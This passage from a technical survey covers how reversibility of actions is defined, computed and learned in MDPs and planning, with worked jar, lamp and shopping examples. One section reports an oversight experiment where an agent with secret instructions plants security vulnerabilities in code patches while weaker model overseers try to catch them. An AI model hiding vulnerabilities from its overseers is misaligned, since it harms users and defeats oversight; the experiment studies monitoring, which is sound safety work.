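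Sampling cannot detect very small probabilities. If a repair takes thirty steps with two actions each, and the agent can't undo a mistake, a random policy completes it with probability 2^−30, or about one in a billion. The chance that any of 4,422 random policies completes it is about four in a million, so the estimate will almost certainly be 0. That is well within the permitted error of 0.05, but the designer can't tell from it that a repair exists. The designer would need about 3.2 billion policies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

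She can find out whether F is 0 without sampling, because F is 0 exactly when undiscounted R is 0. If any policy has a positive chance of reaching the target, so does some deterministic memoryless policy, and that policy has a positive weight in the average. A graph search can therefore settle the question by checking whether a route exists. The difficulty of computing F is not a serious obstacle in practice, because an error of 0.05 is acceptable in a penalty and a claim of irreversibility doesn't need F at all. There are better reasons to avoid F: it depends on the list of actions, and its values are tiny when repairs are long.

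Averages over goals are also easy to estimate by sampling. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER, and sampling 738 random reward functions is enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Each reward function requires solving an ordinary MDP, which takes much more computation than following one random policy, but the resulting measure still gives credit for repairs that take many steps.

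### Return guarantees and questions about every policy

An agent that must remain able to return to its starting state while doing another task has to choose its outward policy and its return policy together. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy preserves this ability with a required probability is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Their theorem applies to an agent that is unsure which environment it is in and assigns a probability to each possibility. In one of their examples, two environments are equally likely, and the way home is different in each. Each environment has a return policy, but the agent doesn't know which to use, so leaving home is unsafe. The NP-hard problem requires a single return policy whose success rate, averaged over the possible environments, is high enough.

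For a single known environment, the problem splits into two easy parts. The agent first computes, for each state, the highest achievable probability of getting home. It then finds the outward policy that does best at its task while keeping the average of those probabilities at the moment of recall at or above a set minimum. Linear programming solves both parts if the outward policy may be random.

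Requiring a deterministic policy can make the computation hard even when the environment is known. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) notes that finding the lowest-cost deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard when the policy must also achieve a minimum value of some other discounted reward. The path-counting argument and the paper's own analysis of deterministic policies both use the fact that such a policy never reaches its target if it visits a state twice in a deterministic environment.

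To avoid the NP-hard problem, Moldovan and Abbeel replace the possible environments with a single average one and subtract a correction for uncertainty. The result is a lower bound on the true probability of return, so any policy that satisfies it is safe, but it also excludes some safe policies. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that putting the jar back always works and otherwise expects the attempt to break it. The true probability of return from the table is 0.9. The correction adds up, over the possible next states, how far the real transition probability falls below its average:

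- for the shelf, a shortfall of 0.9 with probability 0.1, or 0.09
- for the broken state, a shortfall of 0.1 with probability 0.9, or 0.09

The bound is therefore 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. If the required safety level is 0.8, the table fails the test even though the true probability of 0.9 passes. With even odds, the bound is 0 while the true probability is 0.5.

In experiments, the method handled grids of up to 50 × 100 squares and took only slightly longer than planning in a known environment. But the agent had to repeat the calculation after every step, since it learned something about its surroundings each time.

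Under a fixed policy, an MDP eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves, called an ergodic class. The MDP satisfies the unichain condition if every policy produces only one such class. If some policy produces more than one, an agent that follows it can get trapped in one part of the environment, even though another policy might lead out. *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* (Tsitsiklis, 2007) proves that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-complete.

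The proof turns a logical formula into an environment whose policies correspond to truth assignments. The environment has two special states, a and b, plus a "true" state and a "false" state for each variable. In each variable's states, the policy chooses to go to a or b. From a and b, the system moves randomly back towards the variables, so a and b can belong to separate classes only if the policy connects one of each variable's two states to a and the other to b. That choice gives the variable a truth value. From a, the system can also move randomly to a state for any clause of the formula, where the policy has to pick one of the clause's terms, and it must pick a true one to avoid ending up at b. A policy with two classes therefore exists exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

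The result has limited relevance to reversibility. In the jar example, the policy that always stays put produces three classes, one for each state, so the answer is obvious. The same is true of any environment where the agent can stay forever in either of two states. More generally, *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives polynomial-time algorithms for environments in which some action makes a state absorbing, or in which some state is recurrent under every deterministic policy. The hard cases are environments that keep changing whatever the agent does. Whether suitable policies can lead from any state to any other depends on graph connectivity, which Tsitsiklis notes is easy to check.

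### Factored descriptions and the length of a repair

When states are described in factored form, even deciding whether an agent can return to an earlier state is hard. In STRIPS, a standard language for automated planning, a state is a set of true facts, and each action lists the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) cites an earlier result that deciding whether any sequence of actions leads to a goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and researchers generally believe that they are harder than any problem in NP.

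The problem becomes NP-complete if there is a polynomial limit on the length of the plan, because one can then check a proposed plan by running through it. Without a limit, even the shortest plan may be too long to write down. For example, if a 30-bit counter can only advance by one and returns to zero after its highest value, undoing one advance takes 2^30 − 1 further advances. That advance is reversible if any number of steps is allowed, but irreversible if the limit is a thousand. The limited version is usually more useful for safety, since a repair that takes a billion steps would be too slow.

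Undoing an action also differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is generally unknown, as Eiter, Erdem and Faber point out in *On Reversing Actions*. One strict requirement is that a single fixed sequence of actions must undo the action from every state in which the agent can take it. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) showed that deciding whether such a sequence exists is NP-complete when its length has a polynomial limit.

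To check whether one fixed sequence of actions always undoes an action, a computer has to test only one starting state. Suppose an agent can open a window whether or not it is already open. The window ends up open in both cases, so no fixed sequence can restore both earlier states. A fixed sequence can always undo an action only if every fact the action changes is one it required beforehand, and the same goes for the actions in the sequence. The check can therefore ignore all other facts.

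This shortcut fails under a more realistic requirement, where the sequence has to work only in states that satisfy some formula, such as those where the window is closed. The computer may then have to find a sequence and check it against exponentially many states. Morak and colleagues placed this version in Σ₂^P, a class of problems of the form "is there a plan that works in every case?", and Faber and colleagues describe it as harder than the first version under standard assumptions. When actions have uncertain outcomes and there is no limit on plan length, deciding whether return is possible is PSPACE-complete in the variants studied, and deciding whether it is guaranteed is harder still.

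Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extend reversibility from single actions to action schemas, which are templates such as "move any object from any place to any other". Some of the resulting problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, because they depend on undecidable problems in first-order logic.

These are worst-case results, and many environments have a structure that makes the measures easier to compute. For example, the hundred vases don't affect one another, so the relative reachability penalty for breaking k of them is simply 1 − 1/2^k, even though the average runs over 2^100 states. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (Jonsson, 2009) identifies less trivial cases. Its algorithm stores each partial plan as a single "macro" and reuses it, so it can represent an exponentially long plan in polynomial space. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the macros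 for n − 1 discs can be inserted directly into the problem with n discs. The paper proves that the algorithm runs in polynomial time for several classes of environment, including some whose shortest plans are exponentially long. The main requirement is that the dependencies between variables contain no cycles. There would be a cycle if the agent needed a key to open a cupboard and needed the cupboard open to get the key.

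### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers have mostly replaced the exact measures with ones that take less computation. In their gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues avoided the linear programs by first assuming that no state can be reached from any other. Each time the agent moved from a state s to a state s′, they updated R for every pair in which the first state led to s and s′ led to the second. This method is quick, but it is correct only in deterministic environments. If the agent put the slippery jar back once, the undiscounted R for the return would become 1 instead of 0.9. A route that works once in a million attempts would also get the value 1 if it worked the first time.

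For larger environments, Krakovna and colleagues suggested comparing reachability over a set of representative states, but did not test the idea. Relative reachability is an average over target states of numbers between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, 738 randomly chosen targets would estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. That is far fewer than 10,000 targets, but a sample this small can miss some losses. In a room with many vases, breaking a tenth vase after nine are already broken cuts off only one target in 1,024, and there is almost an even chance that the sample would include none of the targets cut off. A designer could choose the targets by hand instead, but she would need to know what was worth protecting.

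Attainable utility preservation (AUP) scales better than relative reachability because it needs only one value function per auxiliary reward. With 10,000 states, five actions and five auxiliary rewards, an AUP agent has to store 250,000 values, compared with 10^8 for relative reachability. Five random rewards were enough in the small gridworlds. But in an environment with millions of states, a reward function that gave each state an independent random value would be nearly useless, because the agent could not learn where the best state was.

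Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) solved this problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using the test suite SafeLife. Its levels are large grids of cells that live and die according to rules based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as building certain patterns, but the reward doesn't depend on the green patterns already present, which the agent can easily disrupt. The researchers first let an agent act at random and trained a neural network to compress its observations into a short list of numbers. They then used a random linear function of those numbers as the only auxiliary reward. AUP agents trained this way completed their tasks while avoiding many side effects, and the method required only modest additional computation.

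One arbitrary goal could protect a surprising amount, probably because disrupting a pattern in SafeLife changes many cells and is hard to reverse, so it affects the agent's prospects for almost any goal that depends on what it sees. If so, the method could miss side effects that happen out of the agent's sight or that the compressed description leaves out, because they need not change the value of the auxiliary reward. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can take little computation in a large environment, but it gives no guarantee about how much of the damage the penalty captures.

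*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) goes further by removing the value functions. It counts the need to compute them among the main limitations of AUP and replaces them with scores from "overseers", which can be any functions that assign a number to an action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for the proposed action and its score for a safe baseline action. After each decision, the weight λ of this penalty changes according to the rule

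λ_new = λ + η · (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of violations and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285, and it takes 19 decisions without a violation to bring it back down.

The main experiment used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

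| Selection method | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Scoring three patches with ten overseers takes thirty model calls per issue, or 9,000 for the whole experiment. Fewer overseers would have been almost as good. In a separate test with a 10% target, the violation rate was 12.2% with one overseer and 9.7% with ten. The amount of computation no longer depends on the number of states, so the method works where nobody could compute a value function.

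The penalty no longer measures reversibility, because the overseers judged whether a patch looked suspicious, not what anyone could still do after deploying it. A designer could ask them how hard an action would be to undo, but the penalty's accuracy would then depend on their judgment. The experiment doesn't show that overseers' scores are as good as value functions. The paper's direct comparison with AUP, in a gridworld where an agent crosses the habitats of several species, used value functions for both methods and tested only the adjustable weight.

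The formal guarantee covers only the long-run rate of violations, and it holds only if the baseline action is always safe and the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it. The paper acknowledges that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after a violation, and a target of 5% permits about fifteen violations in 300 decisions. This may be acceptable when someone can repair the mistakes, but if a single violation can destroy something permanently, raising the weight afterwards is too late.

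## Estimating reversibility from experience

Most of the measures so far need either the transition probabilities or a simulator that can run any policy from any state. An agent that learns by trial and error usually has only an ordered record of the states it has visited, and it has to judge from that record which of its actions it could undo. This is difficult because the record shows what happened under the policies the agent followed, while whether an action counts as reversible may depend on what the best policy could achieve.

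### Precedence as a substitute for reversibility

Grinsztajn and colleagues write φ_π(s,a) for the degree of reversibility of action a in state s under a fixed policy π, and φ(s,a) for its highest value over all policies. An action is reversible if φ = 1 and irreversible if φ = 0. Carrying the slippery jar to the table has φ = 0.9, so it is neither.

To measure φ directly, the agent would have to try hard to get back after every kind of action. Grinsztajn and colleagues use precedence instead, which requires only the order of events. Take every pair that consists of a visit to s and a visit to s′ in the same run. Then

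ψ(s,s′) = the share of pairs in which s′ comes after s.

The estimated reversibility of an action is the share of pairs in which the original state comes after the new one, averaged over the action's possible outcomes:

φ̄_π(s,a) = Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) · ψ(s′,s).

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a glass that falls from a table and shatters. The glass is always on the table before it shatters, so the share of cases in that order is 1. A rubber ball bounces back up, so both orders are equally common and the share is 0.5.

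The order of the two arguments is easy to get wrong. In the original definition, a value of ψ(s,s′) near 1 means that s′ comes second. *Learning to Undo* restates the definition so that s comes second, but keeps the original formula for φ̄. Together, they would give dropping the jar an estimated reversibility of 1 instead of 0. This doesn't affect that paper's results, because its estimate doesn't use ψ. The original paper has a similar slip in an appendix, where one training formula uses ψ(s,s′) as the target for an action's reversibility. Anyone implementing the method should check that a known irreversible action scores close to 0.

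### Three recorded runs of the jar

Suppose an agent has recorded three runs, where S means the jar is on the shelf, T means it is on the table and B means it is broken. The runs are S T S T B, S T T B B and S S B B B. In the first run, the shelf comes before the table in three pairs of visits and after it in one. The second run adds two pairs with the shelf first. The third adds none, because the jar was never on the table.

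| States | First state earlier | Second state earlier | Share with first state earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf, table | 5 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Shelf, broken | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Table, broken | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The estimated reversibility of carrying the jar to the table is therefore only 1/6, although the agent can always put it back. The agent carried the jar three times and put it back once, so a direct estimate of φ_π would be 1/3, also far below 1. Both estimates are based on how this agent behaved, so they don't measure what it could have done.

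The value for the same move depends on how the agent behaves. If an agent alternates between carrying the jar to the table and putting it back, the share of pairs with the shelf first is 0.55 after twenty observations and approaches 0.5 as the run gets longer. If an agent carries the jar once and leaves it on the table forever, the share is 1, the same as for breaking it.

The estimate also depends on where runs start. If an agent acts uniformly at random and every run starts with the jar on the shelf, the expected share with the shelf first is 2/3. The share is 1/3 if every run starts with the jar on the table and 1/2 if half the runs start in each place. A designer with a simulator can remove this bias by randomizing the starting state, but this isn't possible with a fixed set of records.

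### What the theorem guarantees

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

φ̄_π(s,a) ≥ φ_π(s,a) / 2.

If the estimate is close to 0, the agent is therefore unlikely to return under the recorded policy. The proof considers an endless run and compares how often the agent visits the original state s and the new state s′:

- If it keeps visiting both forever, the two orders become equally common. The estimate is then 1/2 and the probability of return is 1, so the bound holds exactly.
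- If it visits s′ forever but s only finitely often, it can never go from s′ to s, and both sides are 0.
- If it visits s forever but s′ only finitely often, nearly every visit to s comes after the last visit to s′, so the estimate is 1.
- If it visits both only finitely often and returns from s′ to s with probability α, the estimate is at least α/(1 + α), which is at least α/2.

The jar is an example of the last case, because a random agent eventually breaks it. When the jar starts on the shelf, the agent returns it there from the table with probability 1/2, so the estimate is exactly (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3.

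A high estimate does not guarantee that the agent is likely to undo the action. Suppose every run starts with the jar on the table, and at each step the agent either moves it between the table and the shelf, with probability 0.1, or drops it. After carrying the jar from the shelf to the table, the agent puts it back only one time in ten, but the estimated reversibility of carrying it there is 10/11, or about 0.91. The estimate is high because most runs that include both places contain a single move, from the table to the shelf, which counts as a return even though the agent never carried the jar away from the shelf first.

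The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, endless runs and exact counts. Extending it to all policies gives the ρ^K/2 bound described earlier, which is of little use for long repairs.

### Cartpole, grass and Sokoban

Counting pairs works for three states, but an agent that sees camera images may never see exactly the same image twice. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to take two shuffled observations from the same run, at most a set number of steps apart, and predict which came first.

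The agents use the predictions in one of two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward when the network assigns too high a probability to one order of two consecutive observations. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold and draws another action from the policy.

In Cartpole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. With no reward except the RAE penalty, an agent learned to balance the pole for 200 steps, the maximum. The researchers then raised the limit to 50,000 steps and applied the RAC filter to an agent that chose its actions at random. With a threshold of 0.4, this agent reached the new maximum, while two standard learning methods, DQN and M-DQN, reached 1,152 and 2,801 at best. The filter had learned only from random runs averaging 20 steps. However, Cartpole suits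 the method unusually well, because the irreversible event, the pole falling, is also the failure the agent must avoid, and because rejecting one of the two actions leaves only the other.

The second environment, Turf, separates irreversible damage from the task. An agent crosses a 10 × 10 field to reach a goal, and any grass it steps on turns brown permanently. An ordinary agent ignored the stone path, while an agent with the RAE penalty learned to follow it. With RAC and a threshold of 0.2, agents spoiled no grass at any point in training, averaged over ten runs, but they learned more slowly.

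The threshold had to be within a narrow range, because agents spoiled some grass below about 0.2 and could not reach the goal above 0.4. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest starting at 0.5 and lowering the threshold until the agent behaves as desired, which requires someone to watch for damage during tuning. In the jar example, the estimate from the three recorded runs is 1/6, so a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would wrongly prevent the agent from ever carrying the jar to the table.

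Random events make the threshold harder to choose. In a further test, the agent walked beside a cliff while gusts of wind pushed it towards the edge. The table gives the average number of steps that a random agent survived with the RAC filter, out of a possible 250:

| Probability of a gust | No filter | Threshold 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
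| 0.2 | 18.7 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 85.8 | 238.6 |
| 0.4 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 | 152.2 | 250 |

A threshold of 0.1 was enough without wind but gave almost no protection with it.

Sokoban was the hardest test because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. With the RAE penalty, IMPALA, a standard agent, consistently solved all 1,000 levels in the set and did visibly better than without the penalty. Ferret reports that only about 1% of actions in the game are irreversible, but estimates that about half the levels require at least one. A filter that rejected all irreversible actions would therefore make those levels unsolvable.

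In one Sokoban example, the agent needs 17 actions to undo a push against a wall. An agent choosing randomly among four directions has about a 6 in 100 billion chance of taking a particular sequence of that length. The network still estimated reversibility with high accuracy. The theorem can't explain this, so the network was probably generalizing from shorter reversals it had seen.

These experiments give some evidence that an estimate can remain useful after the policy changes. The Sokoban network and both RAC filters learned from random runs and still helped as the agents' behavior became more purposeful. Learning from a purposeful agent is riskier. If an agent always visits one state before another, the network will predict that order with near certainty, even if going back would be easy. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge this risk. When the network learns alongside the agent, they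 rely on the agent's policy continuing to change and on an extra term in its training objective that rewards it for staying somewhat random.

### The learned arrow of time

The function h that Rahaman and colleagues trained in 2019, which tends to rise over time, also relies on the order of events. Its values depend on the form of the term that keeps it from growing without limit. If that term penalizes the squared size of h, the exact solution is

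h(s) = (probability that a run ends in s − probability that it starts in s) / λ,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. All three recorded runs of the jar start on the shelf and end with it broken. With λ = 1, h is therefore −1 for the shelf, 0 for the table and 1 for the broken jar. Carrying the jar to the table raises h by 1, exactly as much as dropping it from the table.

Rahaman and colleagues also used a term that penalizes the squared change in h at each step. With this term, carrying the jar in the same three runs raises h by half as much as dropping it from the table does. This is an improvement, but the agent would still receive a substantial penalty for a harmless move. As with precedence, varying the starting state helps. If half the runs started with the jar on the table and all of them ended with it broken, the first version would give the shelf and the table the same value.

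Rahaman and colleagues did vary the starting positions in their experiments. They trained h on random runs in a 7 × 7 world where vases break when the agent walks into them. The function rose by a similar amount each time a vase broke and stayed constant while the agent moved around. In Sokoban, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. In one run it fell again when the agent managed to move the box away, so the rise had signalled irreversibility for a push that was only hard to undo.

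Another experiment added a clock to the agent's observations. The function then rose by a constant amount at every step, because the clock always showed a later time. The jumps for broken vases remained mostly visible, but every ordinary step now looked slightly irreversible. Precedence should have the same weakness, since a network can use the clock to order any two observations. In a real robot, a battery gauge or a time stamp on the camera image could cause this problem. Random noise in the observations did much less harm.

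The approach also needs an environment where random behavior drifts in some direction. In a version of the Mountain Car task with friction, the car lost energy and settled at the bottom of a valley, and h was highest when the car was at rest there. Without friction, the car kept swinging back and forth, and h was almost constant.

Grinsztajn and colleagues mainly criticize the method for relying on random behavior, but most of their own experiments also rely on random behavior.

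### Practising the return, and asking for labels

An agent can also find out whether it can return to an earlier state by trying to do so. Eysenbach, Gu, Ibarz and Levine introduced one such method, Leave No Trace, in 2017. As Rahaman and colleagues describe it, the agent learns a second policy that returns the environment to an initial state after each attempt at the task. The value of this reset policy indicates when the task policy is about to take an irreversible action. If the reset policy fails, the agent requests an outside reset.

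For the jar, a trained reset policy would give the right answers, because it would always put the jar back from the table and never restore a broken one. It approximates the best policy more closely than a recording of ordinary behavior does, because it is trained to return. Its success rate can't exceed best-policy reachability, so frequent success is good evidence that a change is reversible. Failure is weaker evidence that a change is irreversible, since the policy may need more training. The method also covers only returns to the initial states, whereas relative reachability requires estimates for every target.

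Xie and colleagues (2022) use a supervisor's labels to train a classifier that predicts whether a state is reversible. When the predicted probability falls below 0.5, the agent asks for help, and the supervisor resets the environment and labels the states visited since the last reset. The binary search described earlier keeps the number of label queries low. During training, the reward in every irreversible state is lower than any possible task reward, so the agent also learns to avoid these states.

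In a simulated maze with trenches, about 3,260 labels were enough for 200,000 visited states. In two object-handling tasks, the agent asked for 80 and 124 resets, roughly one every 25,000 steps. Leave No Trace and a version of RAE with an added rule for requesting help both needed many more resets. The comparison isn't entirely even, because neither method received labels, but it does show that a few thousand correct labels can prevent many resets.

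A correct label stays correct when the agent's policy changes, because the label depends on whether any policy leads back to the initial states. The classifier's predictions for unlabelled states are less reliable. In the maze, it marked nearly everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. This helped with the task, since the agent had no reason to visit those places, but it would mislead an agent with a new goal in another part of the maze. The opposite error can occur when an agent first meets irreversible states late in training. The classifier may then classify them as reversible, which delays the request for help.

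Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on how much task value an imperfect classifier can cost the agent. If its output is within δ of the truth in every state, the loss is at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − g)²,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest task rewards, and ε is how far the penalty goes below R_min. With g = 0.99 and a small ε, the bound is lower than the largest loss possible in any case only if δ is below about 0.005. The maze classifier was wrong about whole regions, so it was nowhere near that.

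### Learning to Undo

*Learning to Undo*, from October 2025, combines an estimate of reversibility with a function that restores the previous state. The method uses two signals. The first is a running estimate, Φ(s,a), of how often the agent returns to s within K steps of taking action a there. After each attempt, the agent updates it by

Φ_new = (1 − c) · Φ + c · y,

where y is 1 if the agent returned in time and 0 otherwise, and c is a small learning rate. The agent then subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from its reward, so it pays more for actions it has rarely reversed.

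The second signal compares an action's outcome with the agent's current estimate of its value. If the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at most three times that estimate, the simulator returns the agent to the previous state. Values in both test environments are mostly negative, so the rule usually undoes actions that turn out at least three times as bad as expected. If values were positive, the same rule would undo nearly every action, because few outcomes would be more than three times as good as expected.

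The tests used two small standard environments. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a 4 × 12 grid beside a cliff and loses 100 points for each fall. In Taxi, it picks up and delivers a passenger, and each illegal pick-up or drop-off costs 10 points. The averages cover 100,000 episodes per agent:

| Agent | CliffWalking score | Falls per episode | Taxi score | Illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
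| Plain Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.2 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.4 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

Rollback accounts for the whole improvement. The reversibility penalty made plain Q-learning slightly worse in both environments, and the full method scored a little below rollback alone.

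Even the measured benefit of rollback depends on whether undone steps are penalized. In Taxi, an ordinary step loses 1 point and a delivery earns 20. The published averages for the full method match its score of −567.1 only if undone steps carry no penalty. The simulator undid 111.5 steps per episode, close to the 110.2 illegal actions under plain Q-learning, so the agent probably attempted illegal actions about as often as it did under plain Q-learning. If each undone step lost 10 points, the full method would score about −1,682, slightly worse than plain Q-learning. The CliffWalking averages, with 3.4 undone steps per episode, are also consistent with no penalty for undone steps. Rollback removed the consequences of bad actions, but these results don't show that the agent learned to avoid those actions.

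The environments are also a poor test of reversibility. An agent that falls off the cliff goes back to the start and can try again, and an illegal action in Taxi leaves the taxi and the passenger where they were. These mistakes lose a lot of reward, but the agent can recover from all of them. The penalty falls on useful moves instead. As the agent learns to head straight for its goal, it revisits squares less often, so Φ falls for good moves even though they are still as easy to undo. *Learning to Undo* criticizes precedence for depending on the agent's behavior, but its own estimate depends on it too.

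The best starting value for Φ was 0 to 0.1 in CliffWalking and 0.8 to 0.9 in Taxi, so the designer needs to know roughly how dangerous an environment is before the agent explores it. The paper acknowledges that its results may not carry over to larger environments, where a neural network has to replace the tables of values, and that rollback requires a way to restore the previous state, which is easy in a simulated grid but may be hard in a real system. In the jar example, rollback would require a way to repair the broken jar.

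## Which return policies count as undoing an action

A simulator can undo a step by reloading the earlier state. Outside a simulator, undoing a step takes further actions, and a designer has to decide what those actions must achieve for the step to count as undone. Researchers in automated planning have worked out most of the distinctions this decision requires, such as whether the return may fail and whether the same procedure has to work from every starting point.

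In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) start with an agent that notices, while carrying out a plan, that it has reached a state it didn't intend and wants to go back to an earlier one. It needs actions that lead back to the state just before a given sequence of its own actions. If there is no way back, the agent has made what they call a committed choice.

### One procedure for every starting state

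Morak and colleagues call an action uniformly reversible if a single "reverse plan" undoes it regardless of the state in which the agent took it. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, call reversibility universal if it covers every state in which the action is possible. They give the example of a truck that drives from A to B along a one-way road, with other one-way roads leading from B to C and from C to A. Driving on through C brings the truck back to A, wherever the packages it delivers are.

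An action can have either property without the other. If each location has room for only one truck, the detour works only when C is free, so the drive from A to B is uniformly reversible for the starting states in which C is free, but not universally reversible. An agent may also always be able to get back but need different plans in different situations.

Switching off a lamp is an example of the second case if the agent can press "off" whether or not the lamp is on. If the lamp was on, switching it on again restores the earlier state. If it was already off, the agent should do nothing. Both starting states have a perfect reverse plan, but the lamp is off afterwards either way, and nothing in the room shows which plan to use because the action has erased that information.

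Med, Chrpa and colleagues proved in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (2024) that if an action changes a variable without requiring it to have a particular value beforehand, as "off" does with the lamp, no single policy can guarantee to restore the starting state in every case. The same limit applies to fixed sequences of actions, as in the earlier example of opening a window that may already be open. Unlike a fixed sequence, a policy can react to the current state, but that doesn't help when two starting states lead to the same one.

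A designer can limit the claim to starting states where the lamp is on, so that switching it on is always correct. She can also have the agent write down the lamp's setting before pressing "off". The space for this record must start blank, because overwriting an older entry would erase information again.

Best-policy reachability doesn't detect this problem, because R(x;y) takes the target y as given. From the state in which the lamp is off, the undiscounted R is 1 for both possible starting states, so relative reachability gives pressing "off" a penalty of 0. That penalty is reasonable for an agent that remembers the starting state, but too low for a person who finds the lamp off and doesn't know whether someone had left it on for a reason.

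### Possible return and guaranteed return

Med and colleagues also extended reversibility to actions with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if some policy makes a return possible from every outcome, and strongly reversible if some policy guarantees an eventual return from every outcome. The guarantee assumes fairness, which means that if the agent keeps repeating an action, each of its possible outcomes eventually occurs.

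Their models list the possible outcomes without giving probabilities. A finite MDP does give probabilities, so the two definitions correspond to values of undiscounted R. An action taken in state s is weakly reversible if R(x;s) is above 0 for every outcome x, and strongly reversible if R(x;s) is 1 for every outcome. Carrying the slippery jar to the table is only weakly reversible, since R is 0.9. Suppose instead that the jar is hard to grip, so each attempt to put it back works half the time and otherwise leaves it on the table. The agent may need many attempts, but R is 1, so the action is strongly reversible.

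Weak reversibility is a very low standard. If putting the jar back worked one time in a million and otherwise broke it, carrying the jar to the table would still be weakly reversible.

Whether a return is guaranteed can depend on the starting state. Med and colleagues describe an action that airs a room by opening the door and the window. The window must be closed beforehand, but the door may be open or closed. Closing the window afterwards may break it, so the action is only weakly reversible. In a second version, the window can't break if the agent shuts the door first. The agent can then guarantee a return if the door started closed, because it can keep trying the door until it shuts and then close the window safely. If the door started open, the agent has no safe way back, because none of its actions reopens the door without also opening the window.

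When an action erases information, no single policy can guarantee a return to the earlier state, but sometimes a single policy can still make return possible. Med and colleagues give the example of a machine that resets bowling pins after someone has rolled a ball. The machine stands all the pins up, whatever arrangement the ball left. Rolling another ball might knock over the same pins, so one policy could restore any earlier arrangement. But ten pins have 1,024 possible arrangements, and the policy has no information about which one was there before. In the lamp example, a single policy for both starting states can't restore the lit lamp even by luck, because it has to leave the lamp off in case it was already off.

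The table shows the best an agent can achieve with a separate policy for each starting state and with one policy for all of them:

| Action to undo | Separate policies | One policy |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the ordinary jar to the table | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Carry the slippery jar to the table | possible | possible |
| Air the room (first version) | possible | possible |
| Reset the pins | guaranteed | possible |
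| Switch off the lamp | guaranteed | fails for one starting state |
| Toss a coin | guaranteed | fails for at least one starting state |

An agent that remembers the arrangement of the pins can keep rolling and resetting until the same arrangement comes up. It can also keep tossing a coin until the coin lands on the same side as before.

The coin example shows that a designer can't always merge several reverse policies into one. Tossing until heads comes up works for one starting state and tossing until tails comes up works for the other, but an agent that followed both policies would never stop. Med and colleagues prove that merging preserves a possible return as long as neither policy acts in a state where the other should stop. Merging also preserves a guaranteed return if, in addition, the policies never act in the same state, since otherwise one might lead the agent off the other's route.

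### Reversal budgets

A guaranteed return may still have too high a cost to be useful. Canonaco and colleagues therefore give every action a positive cost and define a best-case and a worst-case cost for a reverse policy. For each outcome of the original action, they find the lowest-cost successful route back and the highest-cost route the policy could produce. The best-case cost is the largest of the first figures across all outcomes, and the worst-case cost is the largest of the second.

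An action is k-bounded weakly reversible if some reverse policy has a best-case cost of at most k. It is k-bounded strongly reversible if some policy that guarantees a return has a worst-case cost of at most k. If a policy contains a loop that the agent might repeat any number of times, its worst-case cost has no limit, even though fairness guarantees that the agent eventually leaves the loop. Canonaco and colleagues call such a policy strong-cyclic. For example, putting back the jar that is hard to grip has a best-case cost of 1 and no limit on its worst-case cost.

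For their shopping agent, whose actions cost 1 each except that returning an item costs 10, the definitions give:

| Action to undo | Way back | Best-case cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an item to the cart | remove it, or search again if it became unavailable | 1 | 1 |
| Place the order | cancel or return it, then search and add | 12 | no limit |
| Remove an item from the cart | add it, searching again after each failure | 1 | no limit |
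| Search for an item | try to add it; if that works, order it and cancel or return it | 1 | 12 |

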